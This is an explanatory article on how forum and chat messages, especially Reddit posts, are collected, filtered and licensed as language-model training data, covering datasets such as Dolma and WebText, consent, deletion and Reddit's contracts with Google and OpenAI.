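# Forum and chat messages as AI training data: how they are collected, who consents and what they do to models

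## How forum and chat text reaches a training set

A large language model is a program trained on text to produce text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer runs trillions of words through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next word better. Fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage, adapts the model to particular uses. The text used in both stages is called the training set. It includes books, news articles, computer code and community text, which means the messages, posts and comments that people write to one another on Reddit, Discord, Telegram, 4chan and thousands of smaller forums.

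Developers want forum and chat text because it is conversation. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents a collection of openly licensed text, describes forums as a rich source of dialogue that runs over several turns. For *Testimole-Conversational*, Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti (2026) gathered about 30 billion words from Italian forums and from Usenet, an earlier discussion network. They hope models will learn how people ask for and give help with practical problems, along with technical detail that is hard to find elsewhere. Italian text is also scarce, making up 2% of Common Crawl, a huge free copy of the web, against 44% for English. The researchers acknowledge as a drawback that people on forums also joke, make mistakes and mislead.

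### What "public" means

Reddit is a website of many thousands of discussion boards, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. Anyone can read most of them without an account, but only people approved by the moderators can read a private subreddit. Independent forums look similar, but each runs on its own server under its own administrators, usually with off-the-shelf software such as phpBB or vBulletin. Visitors can normally read these forums without registering, though administrators can hide sections from anyone who hasn't registered.

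Discord is a chat app divided into servers, each with its own channels, and reading a server's messages generally requires an account and membership. Some servers post open invitation links, so joining takes a few seconds, while others admit only people whom a member invites. Telegram, a messaging app, has channels, where administrators broadcast to followers, and groups, where everyone can write. Anyone can read a public channel's posts in a web browser, but reading a private channel requires an invitation link.

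The word "public" covers at least two situations. Anyone can read a post on an open subreddit, and so can search engines. Anyone who joins can read a message in a Discord server with forty thousand members and an open invitation. The two are nearly the same to someone collecting data, but quite different to someone chatting on the server. An invitation-only server is not public in either sense, although a single member with an export tool can copy its messages.

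### Five routes

Probably the largest share of forum and chat text reaches training sets through general web crawls, which copy forum threads along with everything else, without anyone choosing them. Common Crawl has been copying web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) calls web copies of this kind the base ingredient of most pretraining collections. In the open model that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents, Common Crawl pages supplied 76% of the pretraining text. A crawl can also target forums alone. For the Italian crawl, Rinaldi and colleagues wrote scripts that counted up through the thread numbers in each forum's web addresses and saved every post. A laptop from 2006 on a home internet line was enough to run them.

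The second route is an archive, a stored bulk copy that others can download. Its builder usually starts from a platform's API, an interface that lets programs request data under conditions the platform sets and returns tidy records instead of web pages. For *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), researchers used Reddit's API to collect 12,000 posts from the subreddit r/science, with the comments, authors, times and full hierarchy of replies. Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, holds years of such records. Sometimes the platform publishes the archive itself. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, posted bulk copies to the Internet Archive until July 2024, when it began offering them site by site to logged-in users instead. According to *The Common Pile*, many older questions are missing from the new files.

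When only members can read messages, collectors need an account with access. A Discord administrator can add a bot, an account that a program runs, and choose which channels it can read, often including old messages. Collectors can also use software to control an ordinary member's account, but Discord forbids this. On Telegram, a program can log in as a normal user and read every channel that user has joined.

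The fourth route is a data licence, a contract under which the platform itself supplies the content, usually for payment. In the fifth, a forum lets a search engine copy its pages so that people can find them, and another company then copies the text from the search results or buys it from a firm that does. The forum's operator sees only the search engine's visit.

Operators who want to keep crawlers out usually publish robots.txt, a small text file that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should leave alone. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to the workshop slides *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. It remained a custom until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard. The IETF's *RFC 9309* describes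 rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler can ignore them. Some crawlers comply, including the one the Olmo 3 team built to collect academic papers. But robots.txt governs only crawling, so it doesn't affect text collected by a bot inside a server, obtained under a licence, or taken from an existing archive. A forum that disallows one AI company's crawler but allows Common Crawl's still ends up in Common Crawl.

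Nobody outside the companies can say how much text each route brings to the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose. The average score for disclosing how they acquire data was 31%, with OpenAI at 8% and xAI at zero. The average for disclosing basic properties of the data, such as its size and subject matter, was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Only IBM named the sources it licenses, despite wide press coverage of such deals, and outsiders know little about what the contracts cost or whether individual writers get any of the money. The overall average fell from 58 out of 100 to about 41 in a year. Stricter criteria may explain part of the fall, but the share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to the summary page,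 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

### One thread through the pipeline

Open projects publish how they prepare their training data, and commercial projects probably use broadly similar methods. In an invented example, a member of a heat pump owners' forum called nordlys74 writes that her outdoor unit ices over every night and that she can't go up to look because she is recovering from a back operation. She gives her phone number and invites anyone nearby who knows the model to ring her. The first reply is "defrost sensor". An installer called kvist then explains at length how to test the sensor with a meter. A third member quotes the whole explanation and corrects one figure. Then nordlys74 writes, "that was it, thanks!!" A year later she deletes her opening post because it mentions her operation.

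Common Crawl's crawler stores a forum page as a logged-out visitor would see it that day. If a user later deletes a post, the forum's page changes but the stored copy does not.

The next step is to extract the text from the code, menus and adverts on each stored page. The tools for this do best on news articles. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested thirteen of them, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely the extracted words matched the real content of each page. Trafilatura, a popular extractor, scored 0.924 on articles and 0.575 on forums. Resiliparse, which the Olmo 3 team used, scored 0.871 on articles and 0.758 on forums. Many forums label replies as "comments" in the page's code, and some extractors remove comments as clutter, so a question may be kept without its answers.

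Foley had only 113 forum pages in that test, and the score ignores word order, so a tool could score well and still mix up who was answering whom. *AICC* (2025) reports the same weakness on forum and question-and-answer pages, with 0.575 for Trafilatura and 0.767 for an extractor built on a small language model. But it ranks Resiliparse below Trafilatura, so it is still unclear which of the older tools handles forums better.

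Dataset builders may discard the reply structure on purpose, even when they have it. For *Dolma*, an open training set, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) took 378 million Reddit posts from Pushshift and tried three formats: each post as its own document, comments joined into dialogues, and whole threads in one piece. Small test models did best with separate posts, so the team used that format. They suspect that the artificial formatting of the joined versions made the results worse. But their tests covered areas such as science questions and common sense, not conversation, so the result is weak evidence about what dialogue teaches a model. *The Common Pile* keeps a Stack Exchange question, its answers and all the comments together. If the heat-pump thread were split up, the correction in it might no longer sit next to what it corrects.

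The next step is usually to remove personal details, though the order varies. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, describes a pipeline that masks them in the same pass as its quality checks. Dolma's software looked for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. On web pages, it replaced each one with a marker, or dropped the page if there were more than five. On Reddit, it dropped any post that contained one. This kind of filter catches a phone number but misses a mention of a back operation, which matches none of these patterns. It also misses the username, if the extractor kept it.

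Rinaldi and colleagues replaced each author's username with a unique number. This pseudonymises the text, but each person's posts remain linked, and what she wrote may still identify her. The second-largest forum in their data is alfemminile, where women discuss pregnancy, menstruation and many other topics. The researchers assume that members obeyed forum rules against sharing personal information, but acknowledge that some will have revealed it.

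The Olmo 3 team took a finer-grained approach to academic PDFs. They used language models to sort the files by type and asked whether each type was meant for the public. Research papers meet that standard, while bank statements don't. It is hard to say whether a forum post about a medical operation would.

Quality filters, the rules or classifiers that decide which documents stay, remove a lot of text. In Olmo 3, rules on features such as length, symbols, repetition, spam and language cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. One of Dolma's web rules removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, such as "defrost sensor". Dolma's Reddit rules are stricter and drop comments that have under 500 characters or fewer than three net votes. They would also remove "that was it, thanks!!", which is the only sign in the thread that the advice worked.

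Olmo 3 also grades pages with a classifier whose examples of good text include ELI5, questions and answers from a subreddit where people explain things simply. The installer's long explanation would probably score well. Soldaini and colleagues are uneasy with the word "quality" because they consider the criteria in such filters "inherently ideological".

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, and deduplication removes the copies. Exact matching removed 67% of what remained of Olmo 3's data. A second pass, which finds near-copies, removed 23% of the remainder and kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster. If the crawler returned after nordlys74 deleted her post, and the new page was similar enough to the old one, the version without her post is kept. If her post was long, the two pages may differ too much to match, and both stay. A third pass cuts long passages that recur,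 which can include a post that someone else quoted in full.

In the mixing step, developers decide how much of the remaining pool to use. The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used the results to predict the best blend. This sharply increased the share of science and software pages. Of the 9.7 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion reached the final mix, and those with higher quality grades could appear several times. A thread about resistance readings has a decent chance of being included, and a better one than idle chat from the same forum.

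Finally, the training software splits the text into short pieces called tokens and, as it processes them, makes small changes to the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. The thread affects the same parameters as millions of other documents. Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text, but they contain no entry for the thread that anyone could look up and erase.

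### Why deletion stops short of the model

The effect of deleting a post depends on when it is deleted. Soldaini and colleagues left out Reddit posts that users had already deleted, but this check could only reflect deletions recorded in their archive, which ended in March 2023. Between collection and training, a builder can still remove a post if someone asks and the builder can find it. After training, the sure remedy is to retrain from scratch without the post, which the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls computationally infeasible in most cases. Developers can divide the data before training so that they need to repeat only part of the training, but that is little use for a model that already exists.

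Cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, alter the finished model. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of these methods, some aim to remove the knowledge, while others only change the model's behaviour and leave internal traces. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term, distinguishes a model that no longer reveals something from one equivalent to a model that never trained on it. The first might be enough for nordlys74, who doesn't want strangers to read about her back, as long as the model never starts revealing it again, but it doesn't help a person who objected to the training itself.

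Retrieval is a separate use of the same text from training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and pass the pages they find to the model, which uses them for that one answer and retains nothing from them afterward. Deleting a post works much better against retrieval than against training, because a live fetch can't return a post that is gone from the forum, though a search engine's stored copy may remain. A company can use forum text for training or retrieval alone, so permission for one need not cover the other.

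### Three kinds of permission

When a company says it had permission to use forum text, it may well mean the platform's permission. Members accept a user agreement when they join, which gives the platform certain rights over their posts, and the platform relies on those rights to open an API or sign a licence. Most of the five routes include no step where anyone asks the person who wrote the post. Rinaldi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting conversations raises questions of consent even when anyone could read them at the time. Soldaini and colleagues discuss data trusts and licensing schemes that could record explicit consent, and wrote in 2024 that no leading model had been trained on data collected that way. Open licences fall somewhere between the platform's permission and the writer's explicit consent. People who post on Stack Exchange agree in advance to let others reuse their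 writing, though many did so long before chatbots existed.

The community's permission is the hardest to establish. Several people write a thread together, so if one agrees to its use and another refuses, only part of the conversation can be used. A support group may also forbid sharing what members say with outsiders, even if one member doesn't mind. The closest thing to a collective decision is an administrator adding a bot to a server or editing a forum's robots.txt, but that is still one person acting for everybody. Longpre and colleagues found that dataset makers document licences, consent and origins haphazardly, so a developer who downloads a collection often can't tell which permissions, if any, cover a given post.

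## Reddit in open training sets

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages for a language model's training set, but it did not set out to collect what people wrote on Reddit itself. Within a few years, other developers were also training models on Reddit posts and comments.

### Votes as a quality filter

To train GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted as much varied text as it could get. Common Crawl was easily large enough, but Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found serious quality problems in it, and sorting it by hand would have been too expensive. They used Reddit users' votes instead. A submission, the post that opens a Reddit thread, often links to a page elsewhere on the web, and its score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The team collected the pages behind links that scored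 at least 3, as a rough sign that other users had found them "interesting, educational, or just funny".

This gave them 45 million links, the latest from December 2017. They dropped duplicates, cleaned up the rest, and removed Wikipedia because so many other datasets draw on it. The resulting dataset, WebText, had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The largest GPT-2 model beat the best previous results on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on the tests' own data. Radford's team didn't train a second model on pages chosen some other way, so it is hard to say how much the votes contributed. OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, nevertheless credits Reddit with "decentralized curation by design" in its *WebText Background*.

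The users who happen to vote on a link decide whether it enters the training set. Suppose 100 people in a technology subreddit see two links. Eighty of them come for computer games and twenty for help with accessibility. The first link is a guide to choosing a graphics card, and one in ten of the gamers upvotes it, so it scores 8. The second explains how to set up a phone for someone with failing eyesight, and one in ten of the accessibility group upvotes it, so it scores 2. The same share of each group upvoted its guide, but only the first guide scores high enough to enter the training set.

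A third link, to an essay on violence in games, gets 30 upvotes and 28 downvotes. It also scores 2 and is excluded, although it has ten times the upvotes that a page with no downvotes would need to be included. A vote threshold therefore tends to exclude disputed pages as well as unpopular ones.

Frequently shared pages also have an advantage, because only one submission has to reach the threshold. If each submission has a 20% chance, posting a page five times raises its chance to about 67%. A page that nobody posts has no chance. The threshold was low, and a score of 3 counted the same as a score of 30,000, so much of the selection probably happened before anyone voted, when people decided what to post.

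WebText is dated, but developers still use Reddit to define good text. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* was trained partly on ELI5, which contains 270,000 threads according to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025). A page that nobody has shared on Reddit can still score well with a classifier like this if it resembles the explanations in ELI5 or the other training examples, which include conversations with chatbots.

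Researchers also use votes to judge models after training. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared chatbots with human advisers and used the highest-scoring comment in each thread from the self-improvement subreddit r/getdisciplined as the "best" human advice.

### A counting game in GPT-2's vocabulary

A tiny Reddit community also affected GPT-2's vocabulary, the list of possible tokens that developers fix before pretraining. Radford and colleagues used byte pair encoding, which starts from 256 single bytes, enough to spell any text. Software finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list as a new token, and repeats the process. For example, "t" and "h" join early, and "the" soon follows. GPT-2's final list had 50,257 tokens, with most common words as single tokens and rare ones split into pieces.

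In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some tokens on this list made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave very strangely. Some prompts drew insults, and others produced varying answers under a setting that should always give the same one. The best-known of the tokens was "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter discussion, ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat it, and an earlier OpenAI model answered "disperse". One participant had been using such answers to work out which models were related.

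SolidGoldMagikarp is a username from r/counting, a subreddit where members have spent years counting upwards together, one number per comment. Mooraell and davidjl123 recorded the community's lesser counting threads in *Hall of Side Threads* and asked editors not to add any with fewer than 5,000 counts. The username davidjl123 also produced a strange token, "davidjl". The digits are missing because Radford and colleagues had barred merges between different types of character, so letters could join other letters but not numbers.

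Byte pair encoding counts occurrences, regardless of how many people wrote them. A username appears beside every comment its owner posts, so the username of one person who posts a hundred thousand numbers can occur more often than a word that ninety thousand people have each used once. That would explain how the usernames of a few enthusiasts ended up on a list of about 50,000 tokens.

The usual explanation for the odd behaviour is that the usernames were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text used for training. Each token has its own set of numbers inside the model, which start out random and improve as the token appears in training, so the numbers for these usernames would have stayed close to random. This is an inference because OpenAI hasn't released either text, but open data shows the same kind of gap. When Soldaini and colleagues ran a different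 50,280-token vocabulary over the Dolma training set, 223 of the tokens never occurred, most of them unusual runs of spaces. A model trained on Dolma with that vocabulary would learn nothing about those 223 tokens as input.

OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. *A new class of glitch tokens* later found a source for almost every glitch token on a published list. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced automatic detection of under-trained tokens in other models.

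### The Pushshift archive

WebText's builders needed only Reddit's links and scores. Developers who wanted the conversations turned to Pushshift, which had been collecting them since 2015 and also archived Telegram. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes how small programs fetched items, typically through an API, and placed them in a queue. Other software copied the items into a searchable database and into monthly files with one line for each submission or comment.

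Each comment in Pushshift's Reddit archive had its own line, containing its text, account name, subreddit, score, time of posting and the ID of the comment it answered. By April 2019 the archive contained 651.8 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from 2.9 million subreddits, dating back to 2005, when Reddit began. Anyone could download the files or search them through Pushshift's API, which handled 500 million requests a month.

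By late 2019, more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used the archive's data. Some studied political extremism or disinformation, and others studied eating disorders, addiction, sexually transmitted infections and the difficulties of parenting. Baumgartner and colleagues note that relative anonymity makes social media useful for studying such sensitive subjects. But the archive kept account names unchanged, so anyone could gather everything a person had posted under one name.

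Each line also recorded when Pushshift had fetched the item. If someone deleted a comment before then, the archive never got its text. Deleting it later removed it from Reddit but did not automatically change the archived copy. Baumgartner and colleagues describe no step in the pipeline for removing such copies.

Deletion is common enough for this to affect a lot of people. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new AI models, extracted 849,603 submissions from public bulk copies of Reddit and excluded 181,000 of them, more than a fifth, because their authors had deleted them or moderators had removed them. That count includes only the posts marked as deleted or removed in the files, which don't show how many of the remaining posts their authors deleted later.

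In 2023 Reddit changed the terms of its API and cut off Pushshift's access. X and TikTok also restricted outside access that year, according to *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026). Pushshift stopped distributing its Reddit files, but many people already had copies. Soldaini and colleagues noted that the files were still available through torrents, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers, and in some public web archives. Bulk collection also continued, since the public copies used in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* run to December 2025.

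Researchers who collect posts through Reddit itself face limits on what they can get. *When AI Gives Advice* used a test version of Reddit's API for researchers, which provided nothing posted after April 2024. *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (2026) could get only about 200 posts per search, so it combined 120 Greek keywords with every available sorting and date option to collect a few thousand questions from r/greece. Reddit's restrictions therefore most affected people who asked permission, since anyone willing to use an unofficial copy could have avoided these limits.

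### What Dolma kept

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, built the Reddit portion of its Dolma training set from all 422 monthly files then available, which covered June 2005 to March 2023. It downloaded the last of them in May 2023. The finished portion had 377 million documents. The main count in Soldaini and colleagues' paper is 89 billion tokens, though another passage gives 80 billion. Reddit made up about 3% of Dolma's three trillion tokens and was the third-largest source, after web pages and computer code.

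Pushshift's Reddit archive had more than 6.2 billion submissions and comments by April 2019, so Dolma kept at most 6% of the archive. If users continued posting at the same rate until March 2023, the share was below 3%.

Much of the loss must come from the 500-character minimum for comments, which is roughly 90 words and longer than most replies. The team set a lower minimum of 400 characters for submissions because it looked through the data and judged them better than comments. It also removed anything over 40,000 characters.

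Soldaini and colleagues justify the minimum of three net votes by citing research that found low scores are more common deep inside a thread and on comments likely to start emotional arguments. Reddit slightly distorts the scores it reports to hinder spam programs, so a comment near the cut-off could be kept or dropped by chance. The rule also makes it harder for late comments to qualify. In the heat-pump thread, the member who corrected the installer's figure would need three votes from people who had read that far down.

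The team also excluded 26,123 subreddits. It merged several lists of communities that Reddit had banned, then added every subreddit where more than 10% of posts carried the "NSFW" ("not safe for work") label, which marks sexual and other adult material. This rule keeps out a great deal of pornography, but it may also remove frank discussion of sexual health because it excludes whole communities, including their unlabelled posts. Two classifiers then removed sentences that resembled hateful or obscene comments, and deduplication removed "copypasta", jokes that people paste word for word into many threads.

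What remains is largely long, well-liked passages, each cut off from whatever prompted it.

The team separated the posts because its 1.2-billion-parameter test models scored best that way on eight benchmarks. It also tried dialogues, which included only a limited number of nested replies and left out the submissions, and whole threads, which used code-style indentation to show who was answering whom.

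The researchers suspected that the thread formats also brought in more short and repetitive comments. If so, the experiment can't show whether the models did worse because of the layout or because of the extra text. The developers of OPT, a 2022 model, had instead kept only the longest chain of comments in each Pushshift thread, which reduced the data by 66%.

Soldaini and colleagues did not contact the people whose posts they used. They state that they collected no consent, in line with similar projects, and that the posts came through a public API in keeping with its terms. A committee with members from inside and outside the institute reviewed the plans. Anyone can request removal through a form, but they would first have to learn that Dolma exists and might contain their posts.

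### Reddit text after Dolma

The same institute soon stopped using Reddit in this form. For *OLMoE* (2024), it built a new training mix from parts of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, a collection of heavily filtered web pages. The team tried adding Reddit posts and, separately, FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Neither consistently improved test scores, so the team left both out. The researchers write that they "do not have a strong intuition" for why. The recorded reason for leaving Reddit out was therefore test scores, not Reddit's new terms or anyone's objection.

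The test may have been a poor measure of conversational ability. DCLM-Baseline's pages were chosen through repeated experiments aimed at MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and other common benchmarks. OLMoE used similar benchmarks to decide what to add. Reddit text might have helped a model follow an argument or comfort someone without raising its score.

Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has no Reddit source in its main pretraining mix either. Size alone can't explain the omission. Its builders wanted only sources large enough to make a difference at that scale, but Dolma's 89 billion Reddit tokens would have exceeded the 51 billion from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and the 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Some Reddit pages may still have come in through Common Crawl.

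The Olmo 3 team brought Reddit data back in midtraining, a later, shorter training run on about 100 billion tokens of selected text. It chose subreddits on academic subjects and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to turn submissions and their comments into multiple-choice questions. The resulting dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards, contains 21.6 billion tokens. The team used 5.9 billion of them, nearly 6% of the midtraining mix.

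To test the flashcards, the team trained one model on 5 billion tokens of them and 5 billion tokens of web pages, and another on 10 billion tokens of web pages. The first scored 3 points higher on MMLU, and over 2 points higher on a wider group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics. The improvement may have come from the Reddit users' knowledge, practice with multiple-choice questions, or facts that GPT-4o-mini added.

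FLAN came back in the same way. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of it in the midtraining data for OLMo 2, the previous generation. Material that didn't help a model when mixed into pretraining seems to have helped when added later in smaller amounts, at least on tests.

Rewriting a comment as a flashcard probably exposes its writer less than copying it would, because the flashcard is less likely to contain a username or a recognisable turn of phrase. But rewriting also makes the use harder to discover, since writers can't search the training set for their own sentences.

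Ordinary Reddit text has remained in use for smaller experiments. For *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (May 2026), researchers trained models of 150 to 530 million parameters on five sources, including Reddit, which supplied a fifth of the text in the first phase of training for the standard models. These models are tiny by current standards and were trained to compare methods of mixing data, so they provide little evidence about what goes into commercial products.

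### Whose posts survive

Reddit accounts don't state their owners' age, sex or income, and Dolma's builders didn't try to estimate them, though they warn that the collection may over- or underrepresent some communities. In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that about two-thirds of Reddit's users in the United States were men and that a similar share were under 30. Those figures roughly describe the Americans whose votes selected the pages in WebText, GPT-2's training data. The site has since grown to more than 110 million daily users, according to *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, so the proportions may no longer hold.

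In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing this kind of selection favours. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which was trained to select pages resembling WebText, books and Wikipedia, and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Because the filter was trained on all three sources, the bias can't be attributed to Reddit alone. Soldaini and colleagues cite this work when they call the criteria in such filters ideological.

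The Dolma paper also checks its toxicity classifier for bias between varieties of English. It compares how often the classifier flagged comments from subreddits devoted to particular places, a crude substitute for knowing where the writers lived. The rates for any two countries differed by less than 5 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison assumes that people in each place write toxic comments equally often. It also leaves out differences within a country, where other researchers have found toxicity filters removing the speech of minorities. The check covered only English because Dolma discards posts in other languages.

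No comparable check exists for Dolma's vote rule, but some of its effects can be inferred from how voting works. Three net votes are easy to get in a subreddit with four million members and difficult in one with forty, so the rule favours large communities over small ones, regardless of how good the small one's advice is. Within a community, it favours views the regulars already hold. A comment praising cycling will do well among cyclists and badly among motorists who dislike them. A vote filter therefore keeps the locally popular view in each subreddit rather than imposing one opinion across the whole site, and the largest subreddits supply the most text.

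## Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI

Dolma's builders paid nothing for its Reddit posts. Since 2024, Google and OpenAI have paid Reddit for the same kind of text, which they receive in real time and in a tidier form. Reddit didn't ask the people who wrote the posts for permission. A clause in the user agreement, which everyone accepts on joining, lets it sell access.

### What users sign over

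People who post on Reddit keep the copyright in what they write but grant Reddit a broad licence to use it. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the clause when news of the first AI deal emerged. Users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland grant a licence that is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". It lets Reddit copy, modify and distribute their posts, along with their usernames.

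"Sublicensable" means Reddit can pass these rights on to a company such as Google, and "royalty-free" means it can do so without paying the writer. Because the licence is irrevocable, deleting a post or closing an account doesn't cancel it. Only the term "non-exclusive" favours the writer. If nordlys74 had posted about her heat pump on Reddit, she could still publish the same text elsewhere or license it to an AI company herself.

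More than ten years ago, The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content* quoted a version of the clause in which users kept their copyright and granted a "perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, unrestricted, worldwide license". So Reddit probably didn't need new rights to sign the AI deals, although it revised the agreement around the time of the first deal and later added AI training as an explicit example of what the licence allows. Someone who joined in 2014 legally agreed to commercial reuse, but probably didn't expect it to include AI training.

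Users can't opt out of licensing if they want to keep posting in public. They can delete their posts or write only in private subreddits, since Reddit says it licenses public content and not private messages or browsing history. Reddit doesn't share the licensing fees with the people who wrote the posts. It pays some users whose posts earn awards, but that money comes from what other users spend on the awards. When Reddit went public in March 2024, it reserved some shares for active users and moderators to buy.

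### The 2023 API charges

For most of Reddit's history its API was free. In April 2023 the company announced it would charge heavy users, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told The New York Times that Reddit shouldn't give its data to some of the world's largest companies for nothing. From July the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Small non-commercial programs could still use the API for free, within limits.

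Phone apps were affected first. Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost about $20 million a year. Its developer, Christian Selig, shut it down at the end of June, and several other apps closed too.

Many moderators relied on these apps for their unpaid work, and some blind users relied on them because Reddit's own app worked badly with screen readers. In mid-June moderators closed more than 8,000 subreddits to the public, most of them for two days and some for much longer. Reddit exempted accessibility apps and moderation tools from the charges but kept its prices. It also warned moderators who kept their subreddits closed that it could replace them, and most reopened them.

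The protesters were mainly defending their apps, so the episode is weak evidence of what Reddit users thought about AI training. It is better evidence that Reddit controls the text, because moderators could close a community's posts to outsiders only as long as Reddit tolerated it.

### What the 2024 contracts cover

Reddit signed its first large data licences in January 2024 and disclosed them the next month, when it filed to go public. It put their combined value at $203.0 million over terms of two to three years, with at least $66.4 million due in 2024. 404 Media's *Reddit* reports that, in the same filing, the company called posts "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge" for training AI and said it would continue to sell them. The company also told investors that it was "in the early stages of monetizing our user base".

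Google announced its deal on the day Reddit filed to go public, and OpenAI followed in May. *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) gives the price of Google's deal as $60 million a year and cites an estimate of around $70 million a year for OpenAI's. Neither figure comes from a published contract. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) still describes the Google price as "reportedly" $60 million, and the OpenAI figure is less certain because it is only an estimate.

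The companies have confirmed that Google and OpenAI both get live access through Reddit's API, so they don't have to extract conversations from web pages. If someone asks a chatbot about a phone update released this morning, the answer can also draw on complaints posted an hour ago.

In its announcement, Google mentioned both training on Reddit content and displaying it. Google also said the deal didn't change how it used pages its crawlers could already reach, so it was probably paying more for freshness, convenience and lower legal risk than for text it didn't already have. OpenAI and Reddit spoke mostly about showing Reddit content in ChatGPT. They also said that Reddit would build features with OpenAI's models and that OpenAI would buy advertising on Reddit.

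Reddit has since described more permitted uses of its data. On a July 2026 earnings call, Huffman listed training, post-training "to teach models how to talk", grounding, and use as a search index (Reddit, 2026). Post-training adjusts a model after pretraining, and grounding means retrieval. Huffman called these uses "independent decisions", so a future contract could let a company quote Reddit posts in answers but not train on them.

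In May 2024 Reddit published a policy that requires licensees to respect users' decisions to delete their content and bars them from using posts for background checks, facial recognition or government surveillance. In a 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic, Reddit said it automatically notifies licensees when a user deletes something. This is Reddit's own account, and outsiders can't check whether Google or OpenAI acts on every notice.

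A licensee that receives a notice can remove the post from its search index and from the training set for its next model. Models it has already trained do not change, and nothing public suggests that the contracts require retraining them.

Under the user agreement, users can't revoke the licence they granted Reddit, so whether other companies remove a deleted post depends on Reddit's policy and its contracts with them. Reddit could loosen those terms in a renewal without asking its users. European privacy law may give some users stronger rights. A deletion feed is still an improvement on the Pushshift files, where posts deleted after collection stayed.

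### What Reddit earns from them

Reddit doesn't publish its licensing income separately. It reports "other revenue", which combines data licences with paid memberships and things users buy on the site, so the figures below are upper limits on licensing income. They come from Reddit's July results call, its release on the previous year's third quarter (Reddit, 2025), and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). The last two columns are calculations from those results.

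| Quarter | Total revenue | Other revenue | Other revenue as share of total | Other revenue per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $585 million | $36 million | 6.2% | $0.31 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $805 million | $43 million | 5.3% | $0.33 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $895 million | $48 million | 5.4% | $0.37 |

Advertising brought Reddit about $6.50 per daily user in the third quarter of 2026, more than seventeen times as much as licensing. Licensing is still profitable because the posts already exist and sending out another copy costs little.

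If the reported prices are right, Google and OpenAI together pay about $32.5 million a quarter, roughly two-thirds of Reddit's latest "other revenue" figure. Smaller licences and users' purchases would make up the rest. Other revenue rose 35% in a year, which two flat annual fees can't explain. Either Google and OpenAI pay more than the press has reported, or Reddit has found other customers, or its users are spending more.

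### Renewing the contracts

The first licences run for at most three years from January 2024, so the last should expire around January 2027. Up to $136.6 million of their original value remained for later years after the minimum payment for 2024, and Reddit must have received most of that by now. That sum excludes the OpenAI contract, which came later.

Reddit began seeking better terms well before the deadline. In September 2025, according to CJR's summary of a Bloomberg report, it proposed that Google encourage Google users to contribute to Reddit's forums. Executives also suggested a price that would rise as Reddit became more important to AI answers.

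In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit was reconsidering its licence with Google, according to StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). The main complaint was about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Reddit was in effect selling Google material for these summaries, but a person who reads a summary of a Reddit thread has less reason to visit Reddit, where the company could show them an advertisement.

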